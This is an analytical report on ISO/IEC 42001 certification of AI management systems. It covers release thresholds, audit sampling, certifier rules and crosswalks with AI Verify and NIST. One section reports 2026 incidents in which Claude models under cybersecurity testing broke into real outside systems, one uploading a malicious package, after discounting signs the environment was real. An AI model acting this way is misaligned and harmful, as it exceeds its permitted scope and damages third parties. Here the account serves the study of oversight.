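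Control A.6.2.5 requires the organisation to ensure that "appropriate requirements" are met before it deploys a system, and Annex B suggests that these include minimum test results. This gives the bank's release criteria some force, though the bank decides what they are.

Once the assistant is in service, A.6.2.6 applies. It requires the bank to define and document what continued operation needs, which should include monitoring of performance, repairs, updates and support. In Annex B, an example uses the F1 score, a measure that combines two kinds of error. Suppose 120 loan files contain a missed payment, and the assistant flags 100 files, 80 of them correctly. Its precision is 80/100, because 20 flags are wrong, and its recall is 80/120, because it overlooks 40 files. The F1 score is

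2 × 80 / (2 × 80 + 20 + 40) ≈ 0.73.

The bank decides whether F1 is a suitable measure, and whether 0.73 is good enough.

The bank could exclude any of these three controls if it had a justification, but it could not exclude clause 9.1, which requires it to determine what to monitor and measure, when, and which methods will give valid results. It must also keep evidence of the results and evaluate how well the management system works. Because the methods must give valid results, an auditor would have grounds to question a fairness test on ten applications, although the clause does not require the bank to measure fairness.

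NIST mapped its own outcomes to the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. It matched the outcome on evaluating fairness and bias only with the guidance on assessing impacts on individuals and societies, and did not list the guidance on verification and validation. This suggests that fairness is only loosely tied to testing, and that a bank could address it in a written impact assessment without measuring approval rates, unless its own criteria or the law required a figure.

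The standard therefore contains no compulsory metric, threshold or test, though some methods appear in other documents. ISO/IEC TS 4213 covers the performance of classifiers, and iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC DTS 42119-3* (2025) describes a draft with approaches to verifying and validating AI systems. The AIQI Consortium notes that no widely adopted standard fully addresses how to keep performance consistent when an organisation retrains a model or changes the underlying technology. The bank faces that problem whenever the vendor replaces the assistant's model.

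### Two banks with the same result

Suppose two banks buy the same assistant and test it on similar applicants. Both find that women's approval rate is 0.85 times men's, as in the first example.

Bank A had set a minimum of 0.80, so it records a pass. Its managers accept the remaining risk, and it launches the assistant with quarterly fairness tests. Bank B had set a minimum of 0.90, so it records a failure, postpones the launch and requires the vendor to correct the assistant before a new test.

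Both banks can conform to ISO/IEC 42001, even though women who apply to Bank A face a gap that Bank B considers unacceptable. Each bank set its criteria beforehand, applied them, acted on the result and kept the evidence.

Suppose Bank B launches the assistant anyway, against its own release criteria. The two banks would treat applicants identically, but an auditor would have grounds to report a nonconformity only at Bank B. Bank B could have avoided this by first lowering its minimum to 0.80, with documented reasons and approval. A bank that doubts it can meet a demanding target therefore has an incentive to set an easier one.

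The standard places some limits on how low the bank can set the minimum. The AI policy must include a commitment to meet applicable requirements, including legal ones, and the bank must consider interested parties and the impact assessment when it assesses risk. According to Annex B, acceptable values should reflect, for example, expert advice and what interested parties expect compared with existing practice without AI. A minimum of 0.30 would be hard to defend on any of these grounds, but the standard does not specify whether 0.80 or 0.90 is right for a loan assistant.

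### Should the organisation set its own bar?

The main argument for this design is that it suits very different organisations. Annex D lists health, defence, transport, finance, employment and energy among the sectors that can use the standard. As with AI Verify, no single measure or threshold would suit them all. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) describes the standard as leaving the definition of unacceptable or high risk to context, contract or law, so the same management system can operate in countries with different rules.

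The design also helps the standard outlast particular tests. ISO and the IEC published it in December 2023, and since then developers have had to devise new ways to test agents. The duty to review risks after a significant change still applies to agents, but if the standard had required a 2023 chatbot benchmark, that benchmark might now be useless. Committees can update separate documents on test methods without revising the requirements for managing AI.

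One objection is that a requirement to have risk criteria is weak if the organisation can choose lenient ones. Established risk management standards typically base such criteria on explicit methods for determining tolerable risk, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), and most mature safety-critical industries judge systems against criteria set in advance. ISO/IEC 42001 requires criteria but does not prescribe a method for deriving them. *CORTEX* (2025) adds that the standard has no technical taxonomy of AI failures and no way to score the risk of an individual system. Two banks may therefore give the same score to quite different levels of risk.

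Assessing the AI system separately would fill part of this gap. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) contrasts ISO/IEC 42001 with the Fraunhofer AI Assessment Catalogue, which assessors use to examine an application's technical properties question by question. *CEDAR-42001* (2026) proposes a similar addition for AI that controls physical machines, such as robotaxis. Assessors would add a separate diagnosis of the machine without changing the auditor's finding on the management system, because the standard sets no security levels for the machine's components.

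The need to suit every sector is a good reason to leave figures such as 0.80 or 0.90 out of the standard, but not to let organisations keep their choices private. ISO/IEC 42001 requires organisations to make their necessary controls available to interested parties only "as appropriate", and lets them decide who sees the results of an impact assessment. A duty to publish each system's metric, threshold and latest result, with exceptions for security, would work for a hospital as well as a lender, and would let an applicant see how Bank A's system differs from Bank B's.

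## How an AI management system is certified, and what the certificate predicts

Bank A and Bank B need not publish their thresholds, but either can pay a certifier to examine how it sets and applies them. If the bank meets the requirements, the certifier issues a three-year certificate. Certifiers of management systems work under a general standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for auditing AI management systems (ISO, 2025). India's accreditation board, NABCB, reproduces most of both standards in the checklist it uses to examine certifiers, *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026).

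### Application and stage 1

The bank's application lists the scope it wants certified, its sites, its outsourced processes and any consultant who helped build its management system. The certifier must ensure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI. If the bank included its data scientists in the scope but left out the loan officers who act on the assistant's recommendations, the certifier would have grounds to object.

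The bank must also declare anything it cannot show the auditors, such as source code or raw data. If the certifier concludes that it cannot audit the system adequately without that material, it postpones the audit until the bank arranges access.

In stage 1, the auditors review the management system's design by reading the AI policy, the methods for assessing risk and impact, and the statement of applicability, and by meeting the people responsible. Tamura (2025), who works for the American certifier Schellman, puts this stage at one or two days in *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*. LRQA, another certifier, says two days is usual in its *ISO 42001 Client Information Note*. The auditors list areas of concern, which are problems that could become formal failures at stage 2, and the bank typically has 4 to 12 weeks to deal with them.

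### What the auditors look at in stage 2

In stage 2 the auditors check whether people do what the documents describe. They interview staff, watch work in progress and read records, usually over three to nine days or more. At the bank they might pick some of the year's model updates and ask for the fairness test that followed each one. They might also ask a loan officer to show how to override a recommendation.

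The auditors do not normally run the assistant on test applications. The rules neither forbid nor require it, and ISO/IEC 42001, the standard they judge the bank against, does not set a test result to reach. A fairness report gives the bank's own number, and an auditor who opens it checks its date, its method, the bank's threshold and what the bank did next.

ISO/IEC 42006 brings results into the audit in one way, by requiring auditors to determine whether the organisation has achieved the objectives it set for its management system. If one of the bank's objectives is to keep women's approval rate at 0.80 of men's or higher, a ratio of 0.70 in the latest report is a problem the auditors must deal with. If the objective is only "to treat customers fairly", they have little to compare the ratio with. The audit is not a legal compliance audit, so a certificate does not establish that the bank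 obeys lending law.

All of this rests on samples. Suppose the bank should have run 40 fairness tests in the year, one after each update, and skipped four of them. An auditor who checks eight updates at random will miss all four gaps with probability

(32 × 31 × 30 × 29) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 0.39.

The certifier must therefore tell the bank at the closing meeting that sampling leaves some uncertainty, and repeat the warning in the audit report. The bank receives the report but does not have to publish it, so people who see only the certificate do not see the warning.

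### Nonconformities, the decision and the next three years

The auditors record each failure, or nonconformity, against a specific requirement and give their evidence. They must not suggest its cause or a solution, because they would then be auditing their own advice at the next visit. A major nonconformity casts doubt on whether the management system can achieve its intended results, and a minor one does not. For example, four missed tests out of 40 might be minor, while having no procedure for retesting after updates would probably be major.

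The certifier must verify that the bank has corrected any major nonconformity before granting a certificate. If it cannot verify this within six months of the end of stage 2, it must repeat that stage. For a minor nonconformity, the certifier only has to accept the bank's plan for correcting it, so a newly certified organisation may still have known faults.

The audit team recommends whether to certify, but someone who took no part in the audit makes the decision. The certifier then carries out a surveillance audit at least once a calendar year, the first within 12 months of the decision. Tamura puts these visits at about a third of the initial audit time. The auditors sample the controls but always review internal audits, management reviews, complaints, changes and earlier nonconformities. Before the three-year certificate expires, a renewal audit covers all the requirements again.

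Between visits, the bank must tell the certifier without delay about anything that may affect its ability to keep meeting the standard. The certifier can audit at short notice or unannounced, for example to investigate a complaint. It suspends the certificate if the bank seriously or persistently fails to meet the standard, or refuses an audit. Suspension makes the certificate temporarily invalid and seldom lasts more than six months. If the bank has not fixed the problem by the certifier's deadline, the certifier withdraws the certificate or narrows its scope.

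### Rules for the certifier

ISO/IEC 42006 sets minimum qualifications for each auditor:

- an education equivalent to university level
- four years of full-time work in IT or data protection, and a year or more of work with AI
- 24 hours of training that covers audits of AI management systems
- recent auditing experience of at least ten days or three full audits

Between them, the audit team's members must know all 38 controls and the technology in the client's scope, and be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the part of the management system that failed. Team leaders need experience under someone who has led audits against ISO/IEC 42001. Because few such people existed in 2025, the standard for certification bodies lets information security audits count instead until the end of 2027, so the leader of an AI audit may have learned the job mainly on ISO/IEC 27001 audits.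 These qualifications suit someone checking whether a bank followed its testing procedure, but one year of work with AI is little preparation for judging whether the bank chose the right fairness metric.

To protect impartiality, a certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also may not do their internal audits, even under another name, or outsource the certification audit. A person who has worked as a consultant for a client normally has to wait two years before auditing it. These rules remove several conflicts of interest, but not the one created by the client paying the certifier.

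The certifier must also control how clients use its mark. The bank may announce that its management system is certified, naming the standard and the certifier, but it may not put the mark on the assistant's screen or anywhere else that suggests the product conforms. Every ISO/IEC 42001 certificate must carry a notice that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services.

### How long an audit takes

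Certifiers calculate audit time from the number of people whose work involves the AI, counting each person by the share of their hours spent on it. If 12 staff at the bank run and monitor the assistant full time and 60 loan officers spend a quarter of their hours checking its recommendations, the headcount is 12 + 60 × 0.25 = 27.

Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits* gives a table of audit times that the firm attributes to ISO/IEC 42006. For 26 to 45 people, the table lists 6 auditor days for an organisation that uses AI, 8.5 for one that produces it and 11.5 for one with several roles. Ireland's standards authority, NSAI, which also certifies organisations, adjusts the starting figure by a percentage for regulated sectors, complex or sensitive uses, and reliance on third parties. If those adjustments added 25% for the bank, its initial audit would take 7.5 auditor days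 and each surveillance audit about 2.5.

At eight hours a day, 7.5 days is 60 hours. If the bank's statement of applicability includes 30 controls and the auditors spend half their time on them, they have an hour for each control. In an hour, an auditor can read a procedure, talk to its owner and check a few records, but could not repeat the bank's fairness analysis, even if the auditors had the data.

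### Accredited and unaccredited certificates

An accreditation body checks whether a certifier follows these rules. Sigman (2025), in *ISO 42001*, explains that the accreditation body reviews the certifier's procedures and the competence of its audit teams, watches it conduct an audit, and repeats the assessment every year. Sigman also recalls that one organisation claimed to hold the first ISO/IEC 42001 certificate before the final draft of the standard had been published. Sigman's employer, Schellman, sells accredited certificates and so benefits from the distinction between accredited and unaccredited certifiers, but an unaccredited certifier has not been through these checks.

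National accreditors began accrediting certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001 at different times. The American accreditor ANAB had accredited Schellman by January 2025. The British accreditor UKAS accredited its first certifier for the standard, BSI, in January 2026, according to CEPA, a policy research centre. BSI has since added accreditation from ANAB. A buyer who doubts a certificate can ask the certifier to confirm its status and scope. The certifier must do so except in rare cases where the client has asked it to limit access for reasons such as security.

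### Reading the scope

The scope statement determines what a certificate is about. Auditdata (2026), a Danish company, publishes one that shows how much depends on the wording.

| Entry on the certificate | What it contains | What a customer can take from it |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Use of AI to support software development, operation and product improvement, in consulting, and in internal processes | The certificate covers the company's own use of AI at work. AI features inside the products it sells may fall outside |
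| Statement of applicability | Version 02, dated 12 March 2026 | The customer can ask for this version to see which controls the company left out |
| Notice | No authority to label products, processes or services | The certificate is not about any product |
| Dates | Decision on 9 April 2026, first surveillance due by 9 April 2027 | After the second date, the customer can ask whether the audit took place |

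The wording does not make clear whether the certificate covers the AI in the software that such a company sells. A clinic buying the software would need to ask whether "product improvement" includes the AI functions its staff will use.

### How many organisations hold one

No official register counts all ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. NovelVista's *$440M Market Growth, the Rise of ISO/IEC 42001* (2026) cites an industry estimate of roughly 350 certified organisations by mid-2026. NovelVista sells training in the standard and does not identify who made the estimate, so the figure is at best accurate to an order of magnitude.

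Such counts usually come from the annual ISO Survey, which covers only accredited certificates. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) lists 16 standards, including ISO 9001 with 1,474,118 certificates and ISO/IEC 27001 with 96,709, but not ISO/IEC 42001. Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* (2026) announces the next edition, which counts certificates valid on 31 December 2025. Even if the true number of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates were ten times the estimate, it would be under 4% of the 2024 figure for ISO/IEC 27001.

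Many more organisations report taking steps to align with the standard, including 26% of those in a BSI survey of business leaders.

Several leading AI developers hold certificates. CEPA names AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM, and notes that AWS, Google and Microsoft obtained theirs for parts of their AI operations.

### What studies of older standards found

ISO/IEC 42001 is too new for research to have shown what its certificates predict. Published work mostly compares its text with other frameworks or describes a single company's experience, such as TVS SCS UK's. Nobody appears to have compared the AI systems of certified and uncertified organisations. The closest evidence comes from ISO 14001, on environmental management, and ISO 9001, on quality, which share ISO/IEC 42001's structure and audit method.

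A certificate can predict good performance for two reasons. Better-run organisations may be more likely to apply, or preparing for the audit may improve the organisations that apply. A bank choosing between two vendors benefits from the certificate in either case. A government considering compulsory certification needs the second effect, because a rule would bring in companies that would not have applied by choice.

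In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash tested whether ISO 14001 certification reduces pollution, with data on more than 3,000 American facilities that the Clean Air Act regulates as major sources. Certified facilities cut their emissions more than uncertified ones, even after the researchers controlled for each facility's record of emissions and compliance and modelled its decision to seek certification. The facilities chose whether to seek certification, so the result depends on how well that model captured their reasons. It is still encouraging for ISO/IEC 42001, because both standards let organisations set their own targets.

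*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared ISO 9001 adopters with similar non-adopters in a sample of nearly 1,000 California companies. Adopters were much more likely to survive, and among surviving companies, they had faster growth in sales, employment and pay. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not. None of these outcomes measures product quality, which ISO 9001 is meant to support, so a certificate can accompany a healthier business without being strong evidence of a better product.

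Certified organisations also differ in how far they put a standard's requirements into daily practice. In *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (2011), Deepa Aravind and Petra Christmann compared facilities with ISO 14001 certificates and found that those that implemented the standard poorly had worse environmental performance after certification than those that implemented it well. Christmann and Glen Taylor had earlier surveyed 172 firms in China with ISO 9000 certificates and found that the firms chose how closely to comply. The firms complied more closely when their customers cared about the standard, monitored them and were likely to penalise failures.

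This limits a certificate's value as a signal. Suppose 100 vendors apply, and 60 of them follow their written procedures. If the auditors pass all 60 and half of the other 40, then 80 vendors hold certificates, and 60 of those, or 75%, follow their procedures. The certificate raises a buyer's confidence in a vendor from 60% to 75%. A buyer can raise it further by asking for recent test records, as the more demanding customers in China might have done.

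Auditors also differ in what they report. Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at suppliers' factories in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016). Auditors reported fewer violations at factories they had visited before, and teams with more training reported more. Those audits checked compliance with companies' codes of conduct and were not for ISO certification, but an ISO auditor may also return to the same certified bank year after year.

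It is hard to know how much of this applies to AI. Potoski and Prakash could compare facilities because American law requires them to report their emissions in a common form. Lenders do not publish comparable figures on how their AI treats applicants, so to do a similar study of ISO/IEC 42001, researchers would first have to persuade certified and uncertified lenders to run the same test.

### The PIP breast implants

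Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel specified in its approved design. Hundreds of thousands of women worldwide received its implants before French authorities uncovered the fraud in 2010. PIP's quality system had an outside assessor's approval throughout the preceding decade.

The assessor was TÜV Rheinland, a German firm acting as a notified body (an organisation that an EU country designates to assess regulated products). It made eight visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance, and PIP's staff hid the evidence beforehand. TÜV Rheinland did not examine the company's business records or order tests of the implants.

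Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using the approved gel. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's Court of Justice what the law on medical devices required of the assessor. On 16 February 2017 the EU court ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but that if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court added that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but left it to national law whether a patient could claim damages from one. In June 2017 the German court dismissed Schmitt's claim, but in 2021 a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent.

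The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices now requires notified bodies to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and test samples of the product.

An ISO/IEC 42001 audit is closer to the older arrangement. The certifier agrees the dates with the client in advance, makes unannounced visits only in special circumstances, and has no duty to test the product. A dishonest vendor could run its fairness tests on one model and sell the bank a cheaper one. An auditor could catch this by comparing the model version in the test report with the version in the service logs, much as checking an invoice would have exposed PIP. That would work only if the auditor asked for both records and the vendor had not altered them. The PIP case shows that an assessor who relies on a company's own account can miss a deliberate deception for years, though fraud on that scale is rare and the case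 does not show that quality audits are worthless.

### Anthropic's certificate and the 2026 incidents

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

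Anthropic (2025) announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate on 13 January 2025. Schellman issued it under accreditation from ANAB, six months before ISO/IEC 42006 appeared. A three-year certificate from that time would run until about the start of 2028 if the company passed its surveillance audits. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) has an entry dated 21 October 2025 for the standard, and in July 2026 Anthropic still listed ISO/IEC 42001 among the credentials for its commercial products. The certificate was therefore probably in force when the company disclosed the incidents.

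The scope of Anthropic's certificate is less clear. The announcement, registry entry and list of credentials omit it, although Anthropic makes the certificate available through its online Trust Center. The list of credentials is about products such as Claude for Work, so it is unclear whether the scope includes security tests of models inside the company.

If those tests fell outside the scope, the certificate did not cover them. Even if they were in scope, the incidents do not prove that Schellman was wrong to issue the certificate, because an organisation can meet the standard and still have a serious failure. Under its management system, Anthropic would then have to find the cause of the misconfiguration, look for the same fault elsewhere and reassess the risk. If its own procedures required testers to isolate the models, the lapse could be a nonconformity. Schellman could follow this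 up at the next surveillance audit or arrange an audit at short notice.

The incidents do give reason not to read too much into the certificate. In its announcement, Anthropic described the certificate as independent validation of a framework that included "rigorous testing and monitoring to verify systems behave as intended". An audit can support the claim that such testing exists and that staff follow the procedures the auditors sampled, but it cannot establish that the testing is safe in every configuration or that the models will behave as intended when the testing is unsafe.

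OpenAI, Google and Meta reported similar break-ins. CEPA names OpenAI and Google Cloud among the certificate holders, but not Meta. These cases are too few to show whether certification makes such incidents rarer. To find out, a researcher would need to know how many tests each certified and uncertified developer ran, and how many of those tests led to such an incident.

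## What a mapping between AI Verify and ISO/IEC 42001 shows

A bank that has completed AI Verify will hope to reuse its evidence when it seeks ISO/IEC 42001 certification. In 2024 the AI Verify Foundation published a crosswalk between the two. It shows where they cover similar subjects, but not how far completing one satisfies the other. Many of its references also no longer match the current version of AI Verify.

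### What a crosswalk can assert

NIST has published a method for mapping one document to another. It wrote the method for cybersecurity and privacy but expects it to work for other subjects. Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024), in *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines*, use "crosswalk" for the simplest kind of mapping, which records only that two items are related. More informative mappings also name the relation. Applied to AI Verify and ISO/IEC 42001, the main relations might look like this:

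- **Equal.** Both items mean the same thing. AI Verify's outcome 9.7 and control A.10.2 come close, since both call for dividing responsibilities among partners, suppliers, customers and other third parties.
- **Subset.** One item contains all of the other and more. Control A.2.4 requires regular reviews of the AI policy. Process 9.1.1 includes those reviews and also covers acceptable uses of the AI and ways for people to seek redress.
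- **Overlap.** Each item contains something the other lacks. Process 4.2.1 and the standard's impact assessment both cover harm to people, but only 4.2.1 lists the complexity of the model, and only the impact assessment has to consider foreseeable misuse.
- **Supports.** Doing one item helps to achieve the other. Red teaming under process 7.2.1 supports control A.6.2.4, on verification and validation, although a company could satisfy the control with other tests.

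The result of a mapping also depends on what the mapper compares. For example, two NIST frameworks each have an item on managing identities and credentials, one for "users" and the other for "individuals". The items only overlap when compared word for word, but they are equal in meaning if both words refer to the same people. NIST's method therefore has mappers state whether they compared the wording, the meaning or the results of carrying out the items.

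Items that the mapping marks as equal may still need different evidence. The bank's answer under outcome 9.7 describes its arrangements with the vendor of the loan assistant, whereas control A.10.2 applies to every AI system that the bank's management system covers.

Scarfone and colleagues recommend that mappers also record who the mapping is for, its purpose and the reason for each match. They write that a mapping without this information saves people "a little time" by pointing to passages that may be relevant, but users still have to read both documents to work out how the passages are related.

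### The 2024 crosswalk

AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* is a two-column table with no explanatory text. The left column lists the 38 controls in Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 in ten rows, and the right column lists AI Verify items. The table does not specify how the items relate to the controls, and it leaves out the standard's compulsory requirements in clauses 4 to 10.

Each row matches a group of controls with a group of AI Verify items, which makes evidence easier to find for some subjects than for others. The five controls on data are matched with five items, so someone looking for evidence of where data came from has only those five to read. But the seven controls from A.6.2.2 to A.6.2.8, which range from specifying a system to logging its events, share one list of 31 items. The table does not show which of the 217 possible pairs the Foundation intended.

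The crosswalk also predates the May 2025 revision of AI Verify, and many item numbers now refer to something else. For example, it cites transparency items 1.1 to 1.5, while the current list runs to 1.7. Future of Privacy Forum's *Crosswalk Combined with Description from Individual Elements of the AI Verify Process* (2024) reproduces the older wording, so some of the entries can be compared with the 2025 *AI Verify Testing Framework*. The Foundation may have worked from a slightly later edition than the one reproduced there, so the third column is only a guide to what it meant.

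| Controls | Item cited | Subject in early 2024 | Subject of that number now |
|---|---|---|---|
| A.3 Internal organisation | Accountability 9.3 | Access rights for different roles | Choosing and correcting suppliers |
| A.4 Resources | Organisational considerations 12.1 | "In development" | No such item |
| A.5 Impact assessment | Safety 4.1.1 | Assessing how serious a system's risks are | Benchmarks and red teaming for generative AI |
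| A.5 Impact assessment | Well-being 11.1 | Benefits to individuals, society and the environment | Benefits to the environment |
| A.6.2 System life cycle | Fairness 7.2 | Processes for finding bias throughout a system's life | A technical test of generative AI for harm to people |

A bank that looked up 4.1.1 in the current framework could wrongly conclude that red teaming is its evidence for the impact assessment. The item it needs covers how serious the risks are and is now numbered 4.2.1.

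For the control groups on policies, resources and use (A.2, A.4 and A.9), the crosswalk cites only "organisational considerations", a twelfth section that the current framework does not have. This leaves 11 of the 38 controls without a valid reference to the framework. Their subject matter seems to have moved to the accountability principle, but users have to read both texts to find this out. Outcome 9.12, for instance, covers data, tools, computing and staff, the same four kinds of resource as controls A.4.3 to A.4.6.

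The AI Verify Foundation still advertises the mapping on its web page for the revised framework, *AI Verify Testing Framework*, with praise from the chair of SC 42. It does not appear to have published an updated mapping.

### From AI Verify to the standard

Suppose the bank has completed the current AI Verify framework for its loan assistant and has documents to support every "Yes" answer. The table compares the text of the framework directly with that of ISO/IEC 42001, because the published crosswalk is out of date. It covers the main parts of the standard, and the matches are a matter of judgement.

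| Part of ISO/IEC 42001 | Evidence the bank has | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| AI policy (5.2, A.2) | The policy and a record of its reviews (9.1.1) | Possibly the commitments the standard requires, such as to continual improvement |
| Roles and competence (5.3, 7.2, A.3) | Assigned duties and training records (5.1.1, 8.4.1, 9.5) | The same for staff who work only with other AI systems |
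| Risk assessment and treatment (6.1.2, 6.1.3) | Risks of the assistant and the risk that remains (4.3.1, 4.7.1) | Risk criteria for the whole management system, a treatment plan and a statement of applicability |
| Impact assessment (6.1.4, 8.4, A.5) | Likely harm to applicants and wider social effects (4.2.1, 11.2.1) | Possibly foreseeable misuse |
| Testing, monitoring and logs (A.6.2) | Test results, monitoring records and logs (4.1.1, 6.1.1, 7.2.1, 6.7.1, 3.4.1) | Documented criteria for the tests, if the bank set none |
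| Data and outside parties (A.7, A.8, A.10) | Data records, notices to applicants and supplier contracts (principles 1 and 8, 9.3.1, 9.7.1) | Little for the assistant |
| Internal audit (9.2) | None | An audit programme and its results |
| Management review (9.3) | None | Reviews by top management and their decisions |
| Corrective action (10.2) | Reviews of incidents (9.5.4) | A way to correct failures of the management system itself |

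Process 10.1.1 calls for oversight of the AI system by reviewers who do not train or deploy the model. This differs from an internal audit, in which the auditor examines the bank's management system and checks, among other things, whether those reviewers did their job.

The largest gap may be the missing evidence for the bank's other systems. Suppose the bank wants a certificate that also covers a fraud detector, a customer chatbot, a tool for sorting job applications and a model that forecasts cash withdrawals. The AI policy and some of the assigned roles would apply to all five systems. The impact assessment, data records and test results cover only the loan assistant, so the bank would need to produce them for each of the other four. It could complete AI Verify for each one, but ISO/IEC 42001 would also allow other methods and might require less detail for the cash forecasts.

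### From a certificate to AI Verify

Now suppose the bank has never used AI Verify but holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate whose scope includes the loan assistant. Someone who sees the certificate can infer likely answers to a few AI Verify items. The bank probably has an AI policy (9.1.1), assigned responsibilities (9.5.1) and an assessment of the assistant's effects on people (4.2.1, 11.2.1), because clauses 4 to 10 require these of every certified organisation.

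A reader would need the statement of applicability to judge whether the bank logs the assistant's recommendations (3.4.1), tells customers about incidents (1.5.1) or records the origin of its data (8.2.1), because the bank may have excluded the relevant controls.

Several items would remain unanswered even if the bank had included all 38 controls:

- how the assistant scored on safety, robustness and harm to groups (4.1.1, 6.1.1 and 7.2.1)
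- whether the bank tells applicants which factors led to a decision (1.1.4)
- whether the assistant gives consistent recommendations when it reads the same application several times (3.6.1)
- how often loan officers override it (10.3.2)
- whether the bank compared the assistant with an alternative that does not use AI (9.11.1)

The bank may well have records on all of these. For example, it could have measured overrides because of its own risk assessment, but a reader cannot tell from the certificate alone whether it did.

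A test report produced with IMDA's Starter Kit would fill some of these gaps. It would also provide evidence for control A.6.2.4, because the bank's thresholds could serve as the criteria the control requires. It would not help with internal audit or management review. The proposed testing standard ISO/IEC 42119-8 may provide a closer link, since it draws on both the Starter Kit and the AI Verify Toolkit, according to Enterprise Singapore.

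### Crosswalks through NIST's framework

Singapore and the United States have mapped AI Verify to NIST's documents twice. The October 2023 crosswalk (NIST, 2023) matches the 19 categories of the AI Risk Management Framework with items from the earlier version of AI Verify. Some rows are very broad, such as the one for the category on evaluating AI systems, which cites items under all 11 principles. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore’s AI Verify Testing Framework*, the mapping leaves out AI Verify's technical tests because NIST's framework has no testing toolkit to match them with. The Forum adds that the tests can still help a company achieve NIST's outcomes, such as the one on evaluating fairness.

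The May 2025 crosswalk from NIST (2025) is much more precise. It matches each of the 212 actions suggested in NIST's Generative AI Profile, a companion to the risk framework, with one or more AI Verify processes under their current numbers. It also includes the technical tests that apply to generative AI. But it still doesn't specify how the matched items relate, which matters when one item matches many others. Process 9.10.1, on collecting feedback from users and other people involved with the AI, appears beside 19 actions, so a bank that ran one feedback exercise could tick Yes and seem to have completed all 19.

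A third crosswalk links NIST's risk framework to the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. NIST hosts it, but NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* names Microsoft as the provider. Unlike the AI Verify Foundation's table, it covers clauses 4 to 10. It pairs internal audit with NIST's outcome on involving independent assessors, and management review with the outcome on executives taking responsibility for risk. It also contains labelling errors. The guidance on AI policy, B.2.2, is labelled "Customers" in one place, and B.3.2, on roles, is labelled "Management review inputs" in another.

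There is no current crosswalk from AI Verify to the standard, so the bank might try to go through NIST's framework. This sometimes works, as with AI Verify's process 9.12.1, on listing AI systems and their resources. It matches an action under NIST's outcome on inventories, which matches the standard's guidance on resources. But process 9.1.1, on AI policy, matches an action under the outcome on transparency and accountability, which matches, among other things, the guidance on data for developing AI systems, even though an AI policy is poor evidence of how a company manages its training data.

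Chaining these crosswalks is unreliable because two documents that each overlap with a third may not overlap with each other. If the first document covers subjects 1 and 2, the second covers 2 and 3, and the third covers 3 and 4, the first and third both overlap with the second but have nothing in common. Chaining would work if the linked items were equal, but these crosswalks do not identify which items are.

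### Do mappings save work?

AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library* says companies can use the toolkit to "practically demonstrate alignment" with ISO/IEC 42001 "without onerous cost". The foundation also reports a Singapore minister's view that the 2025 mapping will make it easier for businesses in Singapore and the United States to meet their obligations in both countries. Neither page gives a figure for the time or money saved, or an example of a company that used a mapping to prepare for certification.

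The bank would probably save some time. If it already has a record of where its data came from, it has no reason to write another for the certifier. TVS SCS UK, the supply-chain company described earlier, reused existing processes in this way, but it did its own mapping, and the standards it mapped had the same clause structure. AI Verify does not share that structure, so the bank would save time mainly on documents about the loan assistant and very little on audits, management reviews or its other systems.

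A mapping offers this saving, but people may mistake it for proof of equivalence. The language used to describe crosswalks encourages the mistake. In its headline announcing the 2023 mapping, IMDA stated that AI Verify and NIST's framework "are aligned". A vendor could tell the bank that its AI Verify report "aligns with ISO/IEC 42001", which is loosely true, and the bank might believe that somebody had checked the vendor against the standard. NIST tries to prevent this misreading by stating that a listed crosswalk does not imply that either document comprehensively covers the other, but the AI Verify Foundation's table has no similar warning.

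Naming the relation between mapped items would reduce this risk, and at least one AI mapping already does so. Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) NIST AI 600-1* (2025) compares NIST's outcome on understanding and managing legal requirements with a control on identifying legal obligations. It records that the two overlap, that the comparison concerns their results, and that the relationship has a strength of 5. The strength score is still a judgement, but readers can see that the mapper does not consider the two items equal.

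This takes more work than listing related items. For the row on the system life cycle alone, the AI Verify Foundation would have to consider 217 pairs, though it could quickly dismiss most of them. Scarfone and colleagues accept that a plain crosswalk may be sensible when resources are limited. Correcting the old numbers and adding clauses 4 to 10 would take less work, and would at least show a bank that AI Verify has no counterpart to an internal audit.

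## Certifying the AI system itself

The bank's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers its management system, not the loan assistant, and no crosswalk can change that. Certifying the assistant would require product certification, in which a third party confirms that the product itself meets stated requirements. The certifier would need a clear description of the assistant, measurable requirements, repeatable test methods, competent testers, and a rule for handling changes to the assistant.

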